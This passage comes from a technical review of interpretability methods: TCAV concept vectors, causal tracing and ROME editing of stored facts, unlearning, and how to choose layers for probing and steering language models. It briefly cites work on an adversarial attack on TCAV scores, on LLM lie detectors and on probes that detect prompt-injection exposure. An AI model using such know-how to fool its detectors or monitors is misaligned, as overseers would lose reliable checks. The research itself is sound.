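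3. Merge the aligned vectors into one global vector, using an attention mechanism to weight the layers.
4. Expand the global vector back into each layer's activations and compute TCAV scores there as usual.

In GoogleNet, an image classifier, this reduced the standard deviation across layers of the scores for "striped" in the class "zebra" from 0.185 to 0.042, while the average fell from 0.78 to 0.70. For "dotted", which should have little to do with zebras, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019 and the average from 0.46 to 0.37. The method also weakened an attack that altered the "dotted" example images to manipulate one layer. The attack raised that layer's ordinary score from 0.52 to 0.96, but its global-vector score only from 0.38 to 0.49.

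Step 3 directly penalises differences between layers' TCAV scores, so the steadier scores are only weak evidence that the method has found how the network as a whole treats a concept. A second penalty keeps the expanded vectors close to the aligned originals, but it has only a third of the weight. If "striped" affected the output differently at two layers, the training would tend to hide that difference. The expanded vectors also may not satisfy Nicolson and colleagues' condition, because two layers can have equal TCAV scores even when steps along their vectors change the output in different ways. He and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on ordinary photographs, for which nobody knows the correct scores. Elements would allow a stricter test, because its class definitions determine which concepts an accurate network has to use.

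## Choosing a layer to edit stored facts

A concept vector's meaning can depend on the layer a researcher picks, but computing one leaves the network unchanged. Knowledge editing does change the network, altering a few weights so that it states a different fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The usual methods edit one layer or a few neighbouring ones, so using them requires choosing where to edit. In 2022, researchers introduced a method for finding the layer that stores a fact, so that it could be edited there. A year later, others found that the method's results hardly predict which layer is best to edit.

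### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It is a form of activation patching that repairs a damaged run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store every state, at each token and layer.
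2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect of that state is its indirect effect, measured as the probability of the correct answer $o$ that it brings back:

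$$\text{tracing effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the top layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was the peak in the middle layers at the subject's last token, several words earlier.

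Two further results pointed to the MLPs. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. The researchers then restored states while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring them in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs did not produce this pattern. The model therefore seems to need the MLPs between those layers to produce the answer.

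### From the tracing peak to ROME

Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, an editor can write the new fact to any one of these layers.

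Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's hidden activation at the subject's last token, averaged over texts that end with the subject. The value $v_*$ is the output that the MLP ought to give. Gradient descent finds a $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". ROME then sets

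$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ records how strongly keys vary in each direction on ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key $k$ receives a share of the same change, equal to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$ divided by $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$.

The matrix $C$ makes the edit smaller along directions that the model uses often. Let $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $C = \mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$, so ordinary keys vary mostly along the first direction. The key $(1, 0)$ then receives 10% of the change and $(0, 1)$ receives 90%. Without $C$, each would receive 50%.

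Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built of false statements to insert into a model. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the inserted answer was more probable than the original one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original prompt, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

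They also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. However, both peaks are averages over many facts, and they can be close even if the tracing result for a particular fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it.

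### Testing tracing fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison for individual facts, using GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects in layers such as 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually change (layers 4–9).

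For each fact, they applied ROME at nine different layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}.$$

They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer, which they measured by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

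In a linear regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Once the layer is known, the tracing effect therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of the rewrite score.

Much of the 94.7% of variance explained by the layer probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer, since its average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested. When Hase and colleagues scored edits on rephrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points, so its weakness as a predictor doesn't depend on the near-perfect rewrite scores.

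Replacing a fact might be the wrong task for tracing to predict, so Hase and colleagues tried four others, each with four editing methods: ROME; its successor MEMIT, which spreads a change over several layers; fine-tuning of one layer; and fine-tuning of five layers. The table gives the share of variance in rewrite scores ($R^2$) across the four methods.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer alone | Most that tracing adds |
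|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a false answer | 0.677–0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 0.067–0.751 | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the correct answer less likely | 0.643–0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the correct answer more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the correct answer although the subject is noisy | 0.345–0.697 | 0.032 |

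The one exception is fact forcing with fine-tuning, which uses the same noisy input and target as causal tracing. The added 3% is statistically significant, but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still work better than choosing the layer by its tracing result.

The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. Even among the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 percentage points to the variance explained for ROME, so the result isn't explained by facts being spread across every layer.

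### Why an edit can work away from the fact

This result is less strange given that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose that layers 3, 10 and 17 add 0, +4 and +1 to a running total at the subject's last token, and that the model answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. Tracing would point to layer 10. But an editor who changes layer 3 to add −8 brings the total to −3, so the model answers "Paris" even though layers 10 and 17 still add +4 and +1.

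In a real network, later layers also respond to what earlier layers write, so their contributions would change after an edit. ROME accounts for this by running the rest of the network while it searches for $v_*$. The edit's success depends on whether the chosen layer can write something that later layers will turn into the new answer, and the layer may be able to do this even if it did not contribute to the old one.

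An edit can be made at too late a layer, though. ROME writes the new fact at the subject's last token, and it failed at the last layer of GPT-J. The last layer's update can't reach later tokens, which would explain the failure.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. This is close to the conjecture behind ROME, but they find it surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it. The ROME paper cites a study of BERT as evidence that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps are harmful. Both may be partly right, since Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of a network did little harm but moving the first layer was disastrous.

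A successful edit doesn't show that the researcher has found where a fact is stored if edits elsewhere can also succeed. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make this point about edits to activations. They searched for the best possible edit at each chosen location and found that edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model.

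### What tracing got right, and how stable it is

Tracing was a better guide to which token and type of component to edit than to which layer. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, and Hase and colleagues say tracing revealed the role of early-to-middle MLPs there. They add that testing the token choice fact by fact would give stronger evidence.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps, reading the text in both directions. In two of these models, tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Editing also worked best at that token, fairly well at the subject's first token and much less well after the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park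 and Jo chose the layers by trying out edits.

The traced layer can also change with the wording. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few cases, but they cast doubt on whether tracing can identify the one layer that holds a fact. *Moir* (2026) reports that the average peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction training.

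The choice of layer also depends on the form of the knowledge. For rules such as formulas, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-J's tracing effects peaked in layers 2–4 when the prompt used the formula or a description, and in layers 13–15 when it used a specific instance. Its method therefore edits two groups of layers.

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, and sometimes check the choice directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes using tracing to choose layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also testing eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts.

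### Golden layers

Even if tracing can't identify the best layer for each fact, a single layer might work well enough for all of them. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) call a layer golden if editing every fact in a dataset at that layer works about as well overall as editing each fact at its own best layer. They looked for such layers by using a variant of ROME to edit every fact at every layer of three models.

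Each cell gives the average percentage of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicted correctly, first with the best layer for each fact and then with the best single layer for all facts.

| Model | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.00 / 99.93 | 88.97 / 82.56 | 99.74 / 98.87 | 100.00 / 98.71 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.91 / 96.67 | 100.00 / 99.12 | 98.97 / 97.92 | 100.00 / 99.95 |
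| Gemma3-12B | 99.97 / 97.63 | 92.96 / 85.38 | 99.91 / 97.89 | 100.00 / 100.00 |

Editing every fact at one fixed layer usually scores within about two points of editing each fact at its own best layer. The exception is WikiBio, where the gap exceeds six points in two models. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, including a fifth dataset, the difference was statistically significant in nine. But the comparison is biased against the fixed layer, because each fact's best layer is picked after seeing the scores, and some layers score well by chance.

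The results don't show that one layer is special, though the word "golden" may suggest it. On CounterFact, the best layer in LLaMA2-7B was layer 4 when Datta and colleagues used the test facts and layer 2 when they used a separate tenth of the data, but both layers scored above 99.6%. On ZSRE, three randomly chosen layers of that model averaged 95.8%, close to the best layer's 96.7%. The choice mattered more in GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B, where random layers averaged 85.4% and 82.0%.

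Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut, Layer Gradient Analysis. For each fact $i$ in a sample, let $g_{L,i}$ be the gradient of the loss on the old answer with respect to layer $L$'s weights, and $g'_{L,i}$ the gradient of the loss on the new answer. The method chooses the layer with the largest total

$$\sum_i g_{L,i}^\top\, g'_{L,i},$$

after excluding layers with outlying scores. It needs no trial edits and ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

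The justification for using both gradients is based on the size of the edit. To lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount $\delta$, layer $L$'s weights must change by at least $\delta/\lVert g'_L\rVert$, where $g'_L$ is the new answer's gradient. If the product of the two gradients is large, $g'_L$ can't be too small, so a small change is enough. But $\lVert g'_L\rVert$ is already known and gives the size of that change directly, so the derivation doesn't explain why the old answer's gradient should help. In a test on WikiBio, ranking layers by the new answer's gradient alone gave the same scores as using both gradients in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The old answer's gradient helped only in GPT-2 XL, where it raised the overall score from 0.49 to 0.73.

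On average, the method improved a combined score by about 2% over tracing across three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, but it does not reliably find the golden layer. With the ROME variant on WikiBio, the layer it chose for GPT-2 XL scored 74.8%, compared with 68.9% for tracing and 82.6% for the best single layer. On ZSRE, layers chosen by tracing had a higher combined score than random layers in all three models. Tracing can therefore lead to a reasonable layer when results are averaged over many facts, although it doesn't help choose a different layer for each fact.

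### Side effects of the choice

The best layer also depends on what an editor wants to preserve. The table shows the layers where each score peaked in GPT-2 XL (numbered 0 to 47) across the datasets Datta and colleagues used to measure it.

| Score | What it measures | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | New answer to the original prompt | 15–19 |
| Rephrase | New answer to a reworded prompt | 17–18 |
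| Portability | New answer carried over to related questions | 1–29 |
| Locality | Unrelated answers left unchanged | 47 |
| Fluency | Varied, unrepetitive text | 6–46 |
| Overall | Average of the available scores | 16–37 |

Locality alone is a misleading basis for choosing a layer. The last layer looks perfect by this measure, but editing it leaves other answers unchanged largely because the edit has so little effect on anything, including the fact it should change.

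An edit can also disturb other facts stored about the same subject. After an edit to an island's location, a model might describe the island as a university campus. Hase and colleagues tested for this by generating descriptions of each subject with GPT-J before the edit and measuring how much less likely the edit made them. Editing later layers generally preserved the descriptions better, although the other scores favoured earlier layers. Including this measure made the layers' overall scores more similar and moved the best layer to edit towards the middle.

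In models that handle images as well as text, choosing layers separately for each input may involve a similar trade-off. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three strategies on Gemma3. Editing the traced layers scored less than half a point higher than editing the last three layers on edit success, generalisation and locality. Choosing layers for each input raised edit success by another 0.8 points, but lowered generalisation by 2.2 and locality by 0.9.

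### Removing a fact instead of overriding it

An edit that outweighs a stored fact without erasing it is enough if the model only has to give a new answer. Removing private or dangerous information is harder, because the original may remain in the model and reappear. Knowing where the model stores that information could then matter more.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found evidence for this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since fine-tuning only the components it selected often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they also tried locating facts with probes, using a dataset of athletes and their sports. They trained probes on every layer and selected the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which suggests that those layers add the sport to the athlete's representation.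 They then fine-tuned only these "fact lookup" MLPs to replace each athlete's sport with a false one.

These edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, beating the alternatives by more than 40 percentage points when the researchers edited randomly chosen athletes. To test whether the old facts had survived, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Probes showed that early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits, so those edits seem to have changed how the model extracts the fact rather than the fact itself.

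The advantage did not appear in every test. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for instance, most ways of choosing components worked about equally well. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing no matter which components they had edited, so that test could not distinguish between the methods.

Nobody knows exactly which weights hold a fact in an ordinary model, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they did know. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, such as email addresses, and restricted the updates from each group's data to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three methods for making a model forget some of these people, and measured whether the methods changed the weights assigned to those people more than the others.

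The most precise method suppressed the email addresses well, but its AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. A simple method that was given the correct locations scored 0.915, as expected, and suppressed the addresses slightly better. It also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses after further training on other people's details. For phone and licence numbers, the best ordinary method resisted this retraining attack just as well.

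The experiment is evidence that stored information can be removed precisely, but it doesn't help in choosing a layer, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights at random through almost the whole network. They also confined the information far more strictly than normal training does. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally, and suggest confining sensitive information to known weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

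## Choosing a layer to probe or steer

Probing and steering don't change a model's weights, but they share with knowledge editing the problem of choosing a layer. Most researchers either take one near the middle or try every layer and keep the best. A middle layer is often good enough for a probe. Trying every layer takes a lot of compute for steering, and it exaggerates results unless the researcher tests the chosen layer on new data. The best layers for probing and steering are often far apart, so the popular shortcut of steering at the layer where a probe works best often misses the best layer for steering.

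### What a search costs

One pass through a model yields activations at every layer, so finding the best layer to probe usually requires little more than training a few dozen small classifiers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends searching separately for each model. In its tests on GPT-2 and BERT, the last layer was never the best for detecting bias, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases.

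The search grows if the researcher must also choose a token position. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and a full search requires training a probe for every combination of layer and position.

Steering takes more work because the model has to produce new output for every setting. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. If the output is free text, someone also has to judge it.

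A fixed middle layer avoids all this, and for probing it may do almost as well as the best layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer at about 44% of depth before running their experiments on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When they later tried ten depths, the AUROC at the chosen layer, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. The results for bias show that this won't hold for every property.

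### Why the best of many layers looks too good

Suppose a model has 32 layers, a probe on any of them is right 80% of the time, and a researcher tests each probe on 200 examples. Each score then has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 86%, even though every probe's true accuracy is 80%.

In practice the researcher tests every layer on the same examples, and *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) notes that scores from shared test items are typically positively correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 3 points.

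The remedy is to train the probes on one set of examples, choose the layer on a second and report that layer's score on a third. When data are scarce, researchers can rotate the examples through these roles. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) uses nested cross-validation this way to choose among many prediction methods.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much the choice of data matters in models of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. Let $M_s^{\text{test}}$ be the test score of a probe at layer $s$, and $\hat{s}$ the layer that scored best on separate validation data. They computed

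$$\max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

for 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights (pretrained or random). The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer when the researchers chose it on test data, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. An intermediate layer still had a clear advantage in 11 cases.

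Some of that difference comes from choosing a poor layer on the validation data rather than from inflation. This can easily happen if the validation and test recordings come from different people. In one case, the intermediate layer chosen on test data was 0.006 ahead of the output, while the layer chosen on validation data was 0.139 behind it. A better intermediate layer might exist in that case, but it could not be identified using this validation set.

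The effect was much smaller in a study of language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 12 layers in each of 16 models for properties such as a word's last letter. Taking the highest score across layers, instead of choosing the layer on held-out words, raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The held-out words came from the same vocabulary as the rest, which probably made the best layer easier to identify.

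Validation data also have to resemble the conditions in which the probe will be used. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie detectors, and that these layers gave weak or near-chance results in most other tests. Some researchers report results from whichever layer scores best on the final test set. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) states that it does this, describes the result as the strongest decodable signal, and advises anyone deploying such a probe to choose the layer on a separate labelled set.

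### Whether the best layer to probe is the best to steer

A probe needs information that a linear classifier can read, whereas steering needs later layers to respond to a change. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) compared the two in speech recognition. They probed three models for speakers' sex, age and accent, then tried to reduce errors for high-error groups by shifting those speakers' activations towards the average for a lower-error group.

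For speaker sex in the speech model Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best steering benefit was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at index 9 and steering benefit at index 23, where index 0 is the input to the first of 24 blocks. For speaker age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, with probe accuracy peaking at index 13 and steering benefit at index 12. Probe accuracy therefore helped narrow the search for a layer to steer for age in HuBERT, but not for sex in Whisper.

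These correlations are hard to interpret because steering hardly worked. Among 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues reran, no error rate fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points. With benefits this small, a ranking of the layers by benefit may largely reflect noise. But the experiments do show that steering can change a probe's reading without improving the output. In a third model, one vector made the next layer's probe classify nearly 100% of male speakers as female, up from 8%, while the word error rate rose from 36.8% to 36.9%.

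Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found larger steering effects in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, which tested three models that accept text, audio and images. They probed for emotions, added emotion vectors while the models wrote, and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in the text.

| Model | Layers | Best layer to probe | Best layer to steer | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
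| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The peaks are 7 to 10 layers apart, but the correlations are all positive, so a probe still helps suggest which layers to try. The best layers to steer lie between 48% and 74% of depth, which Wang and colleagues call an architectural invariant. That is a strong claim to base on three models, especially since their main steering method had no detectable effect on joy in MiniCPM-o when applied at four layers in this range.

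Their headline figure, that steering in the right region is 26 times as strong, also needs care because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. In Qwen, adding a joy vector at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.55, compared with 0.02 at layer 27 alone. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Even that ratio is unreliable, because the effect at layer 27 was no larger than that of a random vector.

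The direction matters as well as the layer. Suppose the average states for true and false statements differ by $(1, 1)$, and that within each group the first number has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance of that number, which gives $(1/9, 1)$. The first number gets little weight because it is noisy. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore change the first number only a ninth as much as the second, even though the group averages differ equally in both.

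Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these extremes, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Someone who uses a probe to choose both the layer and the direction may therefore choose both poorly for steering.

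### Predicting where steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes replacing the trained probe with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state. The linear accessibility of a concept at layer $l$, written $A_{\text{lin}}(l)$, is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first. If the lens ranks the correct country first for 28 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of", $A_{\text{lin}}(l)$ is 0.28.

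A steering vector should raise a token's probability if applying the output step to the vector gives that token a high score. A trained probe can instead succeed with any direction that separates the examples.

Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", a concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86–0.91 in five models. Many concepts had values near zero for both, which raised the correlation. Among concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84–0.93 in the other three.

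Across the layers of a single model, the correlations were 0.63–0.92. But both quantities rise with depth, and controlling for depth in Gemma-2-2B reduced the overall correlation from 0.78 to 0.51. The next table shows how much steering raised the target token's probability in that model for four choices of layer: the best of all 26, the one with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ (excluding the last layer), the second-to-last, and the one with the most accurate trained probe.

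| Type of prompt | Best of all layers | Highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Second-to-last layer | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The trained probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, so the differences between layers were too small to identify a good one to steer. But always steering at the second-to-last layer did almost as well as choosing the layer with $A_{\text{lin}}$. Excluding the last layer also matters, because $A_{\text{lin}}$ would otherwise pick it for geography, and steering at that layer has almost no effect there.

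Billa also trained a small network to correct the state before the output step, to measure when a nonlinear readout could recover the answer. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", this readout was over 50% accurate from layer 1, while $A_{\text{lin}}$ did not exceed 10% until layer 19. Analogies and word changes showed no such delay. Billa interprets the 18-layer gap for sequences as a stretch of layers where the model holds the answer in a nonlinear form. However, the early state may contain only "Wednesday", and the added network may have learned which day comes next. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks expose this problem.

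Hundia and colleagues use a different measure, which doesn't require the behaviour to have a single-token answer. They project the activations used to build a steering vector onto that vector, and compute

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of examples with and without the behaviour, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1. Since the researcher already has these activations, the calculation needs no further runs of the model.

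On multiple-choice tests of five behaviours in three models, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ gave a median of 83% of the full search's improvement, with 5 runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and gave 97%. The shortcut did worst on hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, steering raised the hallucination score from 0.36 to 0.66 with the top three layers and to 0.80 with the full search. For free text, the top three layers gave a median of 90–100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. The test sets had only 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 prompts per behaviour, so small differences between layers mean little.

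Like a trained probe, $d'$ measures how well two groups separate, but it does so along the direction that the researcher will add, and it can keep rising after a classifier has reached 100% accuracy. These differences may help explain why $d'$ succeeded although trained probes failed. Hundia and colleagues also searched only layers 10 to 31, leaving out early layers where a probe may succeed but steering does little.

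Findings on depth still conflict. Billa found the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B useless for steering facts, but Wang and colleagues steered emotions best at middle-to-late layers. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A factual answer like "Paris" is one token, so a vector added near the end of the network can promote it directly. Joy can be expressed in many words, and the model may need the layers after the vector to select ones that suit the sentence.

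### Steering one layer or several

The effect of steering at one layer may fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate their happiness, sadness and other qualities after each sentence. Probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings well, but using a probe's weights as a steering vector at one layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that the effect had faded within a few layers. When the researchers steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

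Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. However, difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer in the same model, so later layers don't cancel every single-layer change. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probe directions are poorly suited to steering. Steering at eight layers also adds more in total than steering at one, which may account for some of the improvement.

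*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Inserting an activation from a prompt with the desired answer had almost no effect at one layer, but inserting such activations at all later layers produced that answer every time. Replacing the whole state at one layer would have produced the desired answer, so the single-layer insertions must have left part of the state unchanged. The second method's success is less surprising because it also replaces activations at the end of the network, where the prediction is nearly complete.

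### J-lens loudness

In November 2026, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, proposed a way to choose where to probe without training any probes first. It uses the J-lens, which reads a state through its average effect on the final state. The researcher lists the tokens associated with a signal, such as "left", "up" and their translations for direction of movement. The signal's loudness at layer $l$ and token position $p$ is

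$$\log \sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{JLens}_l(h_{l,p})_v,$$

where $V$ is the list and $\mathrm{JLens}_l(h_{l,p})_v$ is the probability that the lens gives to token $v$. The method picks the layer with the highest average loudness, then the loudest positions at that layer.

Dimofte and colleagues tested this on the written reasoning of two models navigating a grid. They cut the reasoning off at each position in the text, made the model choose a move, and used that move as the label for the probes to predict.

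In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was 15 and the best layer for probing was 17, where accuracy was less than two percentage points higher. Accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, so the researchers acknowledge that picking the loudest layer had no clear advantage over picking a middle one. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loudest layer, 27, was also the best for probing, though the researchers had fitted the lens at only nine layers.

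Token position mattered more. At every layer, probes were more accurate at loud positions than at random ones, by 12–16 points in GPT-OSS-20B and up to 25 in Qwen. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed every listed word, such as "left", and the two tokens on either side of it, so these words don't fully explain the difference. The loudness of an unrelated signal, the model's representation of the grid's layout, did not predict accuracy in the same way.

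The lens could not replace the probe. When Dimofte and colleagues used the lens to predict the move directly, it was right 27% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33% in Qwen, compared with 25% for guessing. They also tried to probe for the contents of the grid, but those probes worked too poorly to test the method on a second signal. The evidence therefore covers one kind of information in one environment. Fitting the lens also took most of the computing time.

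### Matching the method to the purpose

A probe for detecting a property should be tested on data like the data it will be used on. A good first step is to try several token positions at a middle layer before searching many layers. A search over many layers should use validation data to choose the layer and a separate test set to score it once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) probes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score on its training data, and chooses its steering layers separately.

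The way to test whether a vector changes behaviour is to measure the output. A change in a later probe's reading shows that the vector altered the state, but the behaviour may stay the same. A difference of means is a better starting direction than a probe's weights, and $d'$ can narrow the search to about three layers. For a single-token answer, $A_{\text{lin}}$ can also narrow the search, though the second-to-last layer is a useful comparison. The next step is to try each candidate layer at several strengths on validation prompts and compare the layers at equal side effects on unrelated text. Random vectors of the same length show how much of the change any disturbance would cause. If one layer isn't enough, the vector can be spread over several, and a test with a stronger vector at one layer shows whether the spreading itself helps.

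Researchers explaining an output should test each layer rather than look for a single best one. They can record where the information becomes readable, then patch it at each layer in turn and check whether the answer changes as the new value predicts. The layers where this fails are part of the explanation. For example, replacing the 21 in Claude's arithmetic worked only in a narrow range of layers, although a probe might have detected the number well outside that range.
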